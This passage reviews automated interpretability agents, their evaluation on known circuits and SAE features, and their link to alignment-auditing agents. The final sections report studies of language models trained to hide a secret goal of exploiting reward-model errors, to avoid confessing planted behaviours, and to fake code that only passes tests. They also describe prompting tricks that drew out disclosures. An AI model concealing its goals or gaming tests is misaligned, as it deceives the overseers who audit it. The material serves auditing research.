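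There are reasonable arguments for both approaches. An agent can create an input that distinguishes between competing explanations, even if no dataset contains one. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* presents an agent of this kind for language models, based on the hypothesis that some features may seem uninterpretable only because researchers usually try to explain them in a single attempt.

The case for a single pass is that prepared results can include weak activations, near misses and the effects of altering the component, as well as top exemplars. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* introduces one way to find near misses, by searching for sentences that are similar to the activating ones but do not activate the feature. If a strong model can work out the answer from such data, further experiments add work without improving the answer.

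### Six circuits that people had already explained

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, put the two approaches side by side. The team, which includes three of MAIA's creators, collected six analyses in which researchers had explained what each part of a circuit does:

| Task | Model | Example | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
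| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" → Mary | 18 | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | As above | 14 | 7 |
| Greater than | GPT-2 Small | A war that began in 1732 ended in "17" → a number above 32 | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | Chief Executive Officer, "CE" → O | 8 | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | The colour of one object from a list | 27 | 3 |
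| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | What is in Box F, after a list of boxes | 64 | 4 |

Four of the components, all in the greater-than circuit, are MLPs, which process the information at each token separately. The rest are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A published group is a set of components with the same job. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, while other heads detect which name appears twice.

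The agent, built on Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. Unlike FIND's agents and MAIA, it could look and intervene inside the network. It could see which earlier tokens a head attended to, and use the logit lens to see which tokens a component's output made more likely. With activation patching, it could replace a component's output with the output from a different prompt and see how the network's prediction changed.

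The agent started with attention and logit-lens results for ten prompts. In each round it listed several hypotheses and designed experiments to test them, often on prompts it had written itself. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

For the single pass, Haklay and colleagues gave the same Claude model the results of all the tools on ten prompts, including patching with ten other random prompts. Claude then had to write its description without running any tests itself. Both systems therefore had causal evidence and differed mainly in whether Claude could choose further tests. Once every component had a description, Claude grouped the components by function.

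The team compared the results with the published explanations in three ways:

- **Component descriptions.** GPT-5, acting as a judge, matched each description to one of the published ones. The score is the share of components it matched to the right group.
- **Group descriptions.** GPT-5 did the same for the description of each of Claude's groups. If it matched a group of five heads to "name movers" and four of the five were published name movers, that group scored 0.8. The final score is the average over groups.
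- **Group membership.** This measure ignores the descriptions. It pairs Claude's groups with the published ones in whichever way makes the most components agree, then reports the share that agree.

Claude could score high on membership and low on description if it grouped the right heads together but misunderstood what they do.

Neither system consistently matched the human analyses, though Haklay and colleagues consider both competitive with them. The agent's extra experiments brought no consistent gain.

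### What the scores could not reward

The agent's work on head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit shows how choosing experiments can help. In the starting results, the head attended to the person who receives something. It could have been attending to recipients, to whoever is not acting, or to the first name in the sentence. The agent tried sentences with other verbs, a different name order, and three people. It concluded that the head works for human names after various verbs but not for companies.

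The single pass could not have revealed this, because its prompts all follow one template. But the judge only had to decide which published description was closest, and "copies the recipient's name" would have been enough for that. The agent also stated in its report that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

The published groups are too broad for precise descriptions to score much higher than vague ones. In the greater-than circuit, the two groups are the eight heads and the four MLPs, so a description could earn full marks just by revealing whether it was about a head or an MLP. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 heads are "value fetchers", so a system that always gave this answer would be right about 63% of the time. Two systems could therefore tie even if one wrote better descriptions.

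Haklay and colleagues found that some of the published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so the team checked 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that declined to call this a previous-token head would lose marks, even though its conclusion was defensible.

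The value fetchers in the entity-tracking circuit raise the same problem on a larger scale. These heads are supposed to attend to the object in the box that the question is about. The team tested all 40 on 500 examples and reported that 28 gave the correct object the most attention less than half the time. One head did so in 2% of cases and another in 90%. Head 24.5 favoured a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases. The original label may describe what the group does together, but it is a poor standard for grading descriptions of individual heads.

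Scoring only the final answer also gives a lucky guess the same credit as a conclusion backed by a decisive experiment. *The Story is Not the Science* proposes evaluating interpretability research with MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator that examines a study's code and data as well as its write-up. A similar evaluator could check whether any of the agent's experiments could have refuted its conclusion.

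### Reasoning or memory?

Both systems could also have memorized some answers before they received any results. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any tools, it put at least 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately.

This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analyses, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper. One exception was the single pass's description of head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Although Claude could largely recite the circuit, neither system got a perfect score on it.

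Claude did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but its rough guess at how such a circuit would work was broadly consistent with the published account. Someone who knows how transformers usually retrieve information can guess that early heads link objects to boxes and later heads fetch the answer. An informed guess will often be right when there are only a few groups to choose from.

To find out how much the two systems relied on their evidence, the team corrupted the tool results for the GPT-2 indirect-object task:

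noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result.

The results are intact at α = 0 and completely shuffled at α = 1. Both systems' performance changed little until α exceeded 0.7, when they did much worse. Memory therefore cannot fully explain their scores, since shuffling should hardly affect Claude's accuracy if it were answering from memory alone.

The lack of change at lower noise levels could mean that Claude was partly relying on memory, or that the original pattern was still visible. In one of the agent's starting prompts, head 9.9 gave 0.87 of its attention to the recipient. At α = 0.7, the recipient keeps 0.26 and the shuffle moves 0.61 to a random token, so the random token looks more important in that prompt. Across ten separately shuffled prompts, though, the random token keeps changing while the recipient gets a noticeable share every time. At α = 0.9, the recipient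 keeps only 0.09, which is much harder to spot.

The drop at high noise also does not rule out that memory helps Claude when the results are clean. Seeing a head copy a name might remind Claude of the published circuit, and shuffling the results would remove that reminder along with the evidence. Purpose-built circuits, such as those Khan and colleagues used, would better separate the effect of memory from that of the evidence.

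### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. The team made two exchanges for each pair of heads. One swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (called KQ), and the other swapped the weights that determine what it passes on (OV). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

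d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change after a swap. It is zero if they do not change.

A good grouping should put heads that are close by this measure in the same group. The team scored each grouping by its average silhouette over all heads. A head's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

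| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, but neither averaged higher than the published groups on any. The agent scored higher than the single pass on two circuits and lower on three, and most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. So flawed human answers do not fully explain the tie between the two systems.

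On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouettes on the swap measure tended to match the published groups better. The rank correlations were 0.32 to 0.74 on those four and 0.03 on the Pythia circuit. Individual runs varied a lot, and the best single-pass grouping for the GPT-2 indirect-object circuit had a silhouette of 0.21, the same as the published grouping. The team suggests using the measure to choose among several runs when the correct grouping is unknown.

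The measure scores only how the heads are grouped, so a correctly grouped set gets a perfect score even if its description is wrong. Two heads that hardly affect the output also look interchangeable, even if they do different things, because swapping them changes little.

### New sentences for SAE features

Agents have looked better on SAE features. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an agent that starts with a feature's top ten exemplars and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or keeps it and tries a different sentence. Its instructions also call for negative controls, sentences that should not activate the feature. Finally, it combines the accepted explanations, so the description of a feature that responds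 to two things can include both.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the one-pass labels of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same exemplars, which makes this a fair test of what the loop adds. The test covered 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three language models. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Model | Activating with new sentences: one pass | SAGE | Predicting activations: one pass | SAGE |
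|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

For the first measure, a language model writes sentences from the description. The score is the share of these sentences that activate the feature at least half as strongly as its best exemplar. SAGE roughly doubled the average score, from 0.30 to 0.59. But SAGE applies almost the same test to its own explanations while it works, so one would expect an improvement.

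The second measure, which is more independent, is the correlation between predicted and true activations, as in OpenAI's study of GPT-2. It uses texts that the description was not based on, including texts with medium and low activations. SAGE raised the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.71, but made no difference in one layer of Qwen3-4B. The loop therefore seems to produce better descriptions, but the improvement is much smaller than the first measure suggests.

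One of SAGE's successes came from testing a distinction that the exemplars could not settle. Neuronpedia's label for a feature in Qwen3-4B was about English contractions with "n't", but the exemplars also fitted a narrower description, "can't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't". For a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to locks in computer code, SAGE tested a sentence about someone turning the lock on a door and confirmed that it had no effect.

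Like CoSy, the first measure does not penalise descriptions that are too narrow. SAGE's wording can also be hard to read. For example, the "can't" description includes the phrase "orthography/punctuation/newline robust".

### One label against four revisions

FeatureExplainer, the agent for explaining features in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, revises a one-pass label up to four times. For each version, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the model. It scores the version on seven metrics, including whether a language model can use the label to tell activating texts from others, how far apart the activations of the two groups are, and a model's rating of how well the label fits the top examples. The agent then writes the next version based on the weakest metrics.

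The baseline was the original label, which the same model wrote in one pass from top-activating examples. A revised label had the best average rank across the seven metrics for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini.

But there were up to four revised versions and only one original. If all five were ranked at random, a revised version would come first 80% of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly that, and Claude's is only slightly higher, on just 60 features. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first for 37% of features, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. In the largest run, with 1,500 features, the original came first 39% of the time, compared with 9% to 18% for each revision.

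The 80% benchmark may be too high, because the revisions build on one another. If they tend to be good or bad together, one of them would win by chance less than 80% of the time. The win rates therefore do not show whether the loop works. Comparing only the last version with the original would have been more informative, especially on new metrics, because the agent had used the same seven to guide its revisions.

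Revision improved some labels and made others worse. One feature's original label, "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", missed that the activating texts were in informal French, and the first revision corrected this. For another feature, the original label about medical research ranked above every revision, some of which had drifted to a mixture of pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word endings.

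With GPT-4o mini, the full loop took 13 model calls and nearly three minutes per feature, compared with one call and seven seconds for the original label. It cost 34 times as much. That is still only $0.006 per feature, but the same money could pay for a single pass with a much stronger model or a much larger set of examples.

### Describing both ends of a feature

DAFI, introduced in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), writes separate descriptions of what activates a feature, what the feature does to the model's output, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to text about tourism. When the agent strengthens this feature, the model becomes more likely to produce names such as "Malibu" and "Kauai".

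Each description has its own score:

- The input score combines how often prompts that fit the description activate the feature with how often prompts just outside it do not. It is low if either rate is low.
- The output score is the share of the increase in token scores that the description accounts for, minus a penalty if it also covers tokens that became less likely.
- The functional score is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the stated connection.

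If any score is below its threshold, DAFI diagnoses the problem, gathers more evidence or changes the description, and tries again, for up to ten rounds. The one-pass baseline is DAFI's own first description of each feature. Between the first and final descriptions of 250 features, the average input score rose from 83% to 93%, the output score from 33% to 70%, and the functional score from 3.0 to 4.0. The share of features that passed every threshold rose from 8% to 80%.

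These gains are probably overstated, because DAFI is evaluated on the same scores it tries to improve. It reports the scores from its best round, so some of them will be high by chance. DAFI can also respond to a low output score by replacing the prompts on which it measures the feature's effect. A higher score may then reflect prompts that suit the description rather than a better description. DAFI's tests also lacked a comparison with repeated independent attempts, which SAIA's tests included.

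Liu and colleagues checked the judging. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass decisions matched the original judge's 87% of the time for the output score and 80% for the functional score. Two of the researchers rated 40 features without seeing the scores, and their decisions matched the functional score on 95% and 92.5% of the features. These checks make the final functional scores more credible, but they covered final descriptions and did not measure how much the loop had improved them.

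DAFI also had a higher input score than SAGE, 91% compared with 78% on 100 features. Both are agents, so this comparison doesn't show whether agents beat one-pass methods. Prompts just outside SAGE's descriptions activated the feature 27% of the time, which suggests that some descriptions were too narrow.

SAGE's scores in this test and in its original paper are not directly comparable, because the thresholds and prompts differ. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that scores for SAE explanations depend on choices in the evaluation pipeline, so differences between scores from different papers may not reflect differences between the features or methods.

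### When further experiments help

Further experiments help more when the starting evidence is poor. DAFI normally starts with activating texts from Neuronpedia, and on 100 features its loop raised the input score by 9.3 points, from 82.1% to 91.4%. Liu and colleagues also tried starting with single tokens and no surrounding text. The first descriptions scored 72.7%, and the loop raised this by 15.8 points, to 88.5%. A lower start leaves more room to improve, and the final score was still 2.9 points below the one reached with Neuronpedia's texts.

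Earlier agents showed a similar pattern. In FIND, extra experiments helped GPT-4 with relations but not with concepts, which it could nearly identify from two good examples. Generating images helped MAIA much more on CLIP-RN50 than on ResNet-152, where exemplars alone had given a better result.

Better preparation can sometimes replace experiments that an agent picks itself. For one feature, the 45 examples from Neuronpedia mostly highlighted the English word "the". DAFI's scan of the whole vocabulary showed that the feature also responded to Italian words such as "nella", meaning "in the". DAFI always runs this scan first, so any one-pass method could use it too. The agent requested another scan for only five of the 100 features.

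One of those five shows how an agent can help when a response depends on several conditions. No token activated the feature by itself. The agent then tried 50,000 random tokens after the word "Despite", and four activated it. A full scan with "Despite" found 39, including "flawless" and "manageable". A fixed scan would have needed to pair every token with every possible preceding token, about 65 billion combinations for Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, while the agent needed to find only one useful context. SAIA's self-check was similarly useful for detectors that required two cues.

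Causal questions are the other promising case, because examples of what activates a feature often don't show what the feature does. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features whose inputs and outputs both had good descriptions. In 71% of them, the input and output had different meanings, such as tourism for the input and names of destinations for the output. One feature responded to the word "progress" but promoted British forms such as "whilst", with no apparent connection.

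A one-pass method can also use causal evidence. Token Change, for example, describes a feature from the tokens that become more likely when a researcher strengthens that feature. Its output score on 100 features was 28%, compared with 67% for DAFI, but DAFI was working to raise that score and used about 157 times as many tokens. In the circuit experiments by Haklay and colleagues, where the grading was separate from the agent's own work, a single pass over randomly chosen patching results did as well as the agent. Answering a causal question requires interventions, but it has not yet been shown that an agent needs to choose them.

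## Where was the method used next, and what did auditing agents take from it?

In 2026, researchers adapted the method to describe neurons in monkey brains. By then, several of the people behind FIND and MAIA had moved on to language models. Agents that audit language models for hidden behaviour work in much the same way as theirs, but there is little published evidence that the auditing teams took the design from them.

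### Describing monkey neurons in words

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) described 438 neurons from V1, the primary visual cortex, and 205 from V4, a later visual area. Neuroscientists have good mathematical descriptions of V1 neurons, which respond to edges at particular angles, but no general framework for V4. Rott Shaham helped design the study, which the team present as extending the work on FIND and MAIA to biological neurons.

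A monkey can look at only so many pictures in a recording session. The team therefore ran their tests on a digital twin, a neural network that predicts how each recorded neuron would respond to any picture. They kept only the neurons that the twin predicted reasonably well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The procedure has three stages:

1. The twin predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The team take the 15 with the highest predicted responses and, for neurons that are fairly active at rest, also the 15 with the lowest.
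2. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro writes a detailed caption for each photograph. It then reads the captions and describes what activates the neuron and what suppresses it.
3. Gemini turns each description into 15 prompts, an image generator makes the pictures, and the twin predicts the neuron's response to them.

Gemini compares captions rather than pictures because, according to Lad and colleagues, current models are better at finding similarities across many texts than across many images. The team also wanted visual terms instead of object names, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" for an eye.

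Image generators are poor at placing a feature at an exact angle, so in the third stage the team rotated, shifted and resized each picture and kept the version with the most extreme predicted response. A description passed if the response to its best picture was in the top 5% of responses to the 1.2 million photographs, or in the bottom 5% for suppression. The team also reported results for a stricter 1% threshold and adjusted random photographs in the same way for comparison.

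| Area and aim | Neurons | Within 5%: described | Within 5%: random | Within 1%: described | Within 1%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activate | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppress | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, activate | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppress | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The random photographs do not seem to have had an equal chance. The best of 15 unadjusted random photographs would land in the top 5% about 54% of the time, so the published 8.8% cannot be a best-of-15 figure. The 56.6% for suppressing V1 neurons is hardly better than that 54% chance rate. The results at the 1% threshold are more convincing, because the best of 15 such photographs would pass only about 14% of the time.

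Even the top 1% contains 12,000 photographs, but the description came from the top 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures may activate a neuron less than the photographs that defined it. As with CoSy, a description that is too narrow can still pass the test.

The team also tested whether neurons with similar responses had similar descriptions, a check that did not rely on extreme responses, and found correlations of 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. When they compared the neurons' top photographs instead of the descriptions, the correlations were 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1, so putting a neuron's preferences into words loses information, especially in V1.

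Lad and colleagues treat V1 as a test with a known answer, and their procedure rediscovered edges and their angles without being given any neuroscience. But Gemini's training data very probably included material about V1, so this result is weaker evidence than a correct description of a synthetic neuron would be. The team did not show the generated pictures to live monkeys. They warn that Gemini, the image generator and the twin may share biases because their training data overlap heavily with ImageNet.

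The team call the procedure a closed loop, but it is a one-pass method followed by a predictive test, and they never use the results of the third stage to revise the description. Lad and colleagues say that a natural next step is to let an agent choose the next experiment, since each experiment on a digital twin takes very little time or effort.

### Who took the work to language models

Sarah Schwettmann, who led FIND and MAIA with Rott Shaham, co-founded Transluce, a non-profit research lab. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, lists Schwettmann as the lab's chief scientist and Neil Chowdhury, who also helped create FIND, as a member of its founding team. Transluce's founders wrote in their opening letter that they wanted "teams of AI agents" to map the inside of AI systems. They demonstrated a pipeline for describing neurons, an interface for inspecting and steering them,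 and an agent that searches for behaviour a user specifies.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They trained a small model to write the descriptions with little compute, and reported that these matched a human expert's on automated measures. This continued the work on neuron descriptions but did not use the agent's loop of experiments, which would have taken a lot of compute to run on every neuron.

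Transluce later used agents to study model behaviour. In 2025, Chowdhury, Schwettmann and two colleagues trained "investigator agents" to find prompts that make a language model behave in a specified harmful way. These agents learn from repeated attempts which prompts work, whereas FIND's agents and MAIA were ordinary pretrained models following instructions.

FIND and MAIA had a documented influence on agents that explain parts of language models. Rott Shaham, Jacob Andreas and Antonio Torralba at MIT later worked with Haklay and colleagues on the agent for language-model circuits. Haklay and colleagues credit MAIA with showing that an agent can design its own experiments. Khan and colleagues, who tested agents on purpose-built circuits, cite both FIND and MAIA.

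### Did the auditing teams build on FIND and MAIA?

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or habits that its developer does not want. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* introduced three agents for such audits. One investigates a model freely, one builds tests for a given behaviour, and one holds many probing conversations at once. The paper's introduction mentions neither FIND nor MAIA, so it gives no evidence that they influenced the agents. They may still have done so, since an introduction need not credit every predecessor.

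The report's stated starting point was an experiment with human auditors. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes training a model to have a secret goal and asking four teams of researchers to find it. The paper cites neither FIND nor MAIA, though it cites Transluce's neuron descriptions when discussing information that a model has but does not disclose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also omits FIND and MAIA but cites Transluce's investigator agents.

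The documented link between MAIA and auditing agents is through Schwettmann's later work at Transluce. It consists of citations for particular points, not a statement that anyone copied a design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, puts MAIA under the same heading as agents that detect deception. This grouping shows how the field now classifies MAIA, but not where the auditing teams got their ideas.

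The resemblance could easily have arisen independently, because a language model needs tools and access to their results to investigate anything, and checking whether it succeeded requires cases with known answers. The auditing teams also had a closer precedent, since Anthropic's agents were doing a task that human auditors had already done.

### How similar are the designs?

| | MAIA | Auditing agents |
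|---|---|---|
| Object of study | Usually one neuron | A whole language model |
| Question | What does this unit respond to? | What is wrong with this model? |
| Tools | Finding, making and editing pictures | Chat, with extras such as training-data search or SAE features |
| Usual first evidence | Exemplars | No fixed equivalent |
| Known answer | Label of a synthetic neuron | Behaviour that researchers trained in |
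| Can the object conceal its behaviour? | No | Yes |

Anthropic's investigator agent most closely resembles MAIA in its loop of forming, testing and revising hypotheses. In one of Anthropic's examples, the investigator used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then checked. Anthropic also found that the investigator tended to fixate on early hypotheses, much as MAIA sometimes settled on a description too soon.

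The tools differ in how much work the agent has to do. MAIA wrote Python programs, so it could run many pictures through a neuron in one experiment. In AuditBench, the agent itself mostly had to write each message to the model, and it often tried too few messages. The most useful tools in AuditBench had a second language model write a varied batch of prompts and run them all.

Exemplars have no simple counterpart for conversations, because a neuron returns a number that ranks every photograph and a conversation doesn't. In one version of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had a separate auditing agent hold conversations with the model, rated each conversation for how concerning and bizarre it was, and gave the investigator summaries of the top 50. The summaries helped with some behaviours but slightly lowered the investigator's overall success. Investigators that read them questioned the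 model about a third as often, and half of these investigators used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Ranking conversations by how concerning they are also assumes what kind of problem the agent is looking for, whereas exemplars show what a neuron responds to.

In both fields, testing agents against known answers can leave correct findings uncredited. An agent could describe FIND's "road transport" neuron correctly and still miss the official label. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may have other bad habits from the original model, so an agent may get no credit for finding a real problem. They checked that each model showed its planted behaviour more often than the original did, much as FIND's creators checked that their neurons responded to the right words.

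Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents that explicitly discussed its hidden goal, and three of the human teams found some of those documents in the training data. If a goal emerged gradually during ordinary training, the data might contain no such documents.

### A model that can hide the answer

A neuron's activation does not depend on the purpose of the experiment. A badly drawn picture could mislead MAIA, but the activation it measured was always accurate. A language model, however, can give a misleading answer when an agent asks about its goals, and it may behave well whenever a conversation looks like a test.

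Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal its goal of pleasing reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors, and it began to exploit the other five as well. One of the 47 was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to such errors, so the model learned to keep its goal secret.

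How often this model revealed the supposed errors depended heavily on how the researchers prompted it. When they had it write both sides of a conversation about its goals, the assistant's lines revealed the errors in about 0.2% of conversations and the user's lines in 1.2%. When it continued plain text about "the assistant", outside any chat, 11.4% of the continuations revealed crucial information about the errors. Its training had mainly taught it not to reveal them when writing as the assistant.

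MAIA never needed to look for such loopholes. Its search for biases in an image classifier was closer to an audit than its work on neurons was, but the classifier could not hide anything, and MAIA examined only one class of object at a time. An auditing agent may have to consider flattery, false citations, secret political loyalties and faulty code, without being told which are likely.

Anthropic reported that its investigator agent succeeded on the model with the hidden goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and in 42% when many investigators worked in parallel and another loop combined their findings. Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, so the figures may not carry over to other models.

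### Auditing agents in 2026

AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours and were trained further to avoid disclosing it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, ends with ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. This scoring is more lenient than in MAIA's tests, which graded a single description, but the range of possible answers is much wider.

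Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for looking inside the model helped less than better ways of prompting it. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best addition was a tool that wrote many pieces of plain text for the model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. SAE features made little difference overall but helped with some models. One of these models had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the agent found in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with SAE features, and 15 of 16 with the plain-text tool.

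The agent sometimes failed even when it had useful evidence. One model had a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The SAE features pointed to programming contests and their input and output formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for that habit. Sheshadri and colleagues say that such gaps may narrow as agents become more capable. No tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone on the models with the strongest training against confession and no documents describing their behaviour.
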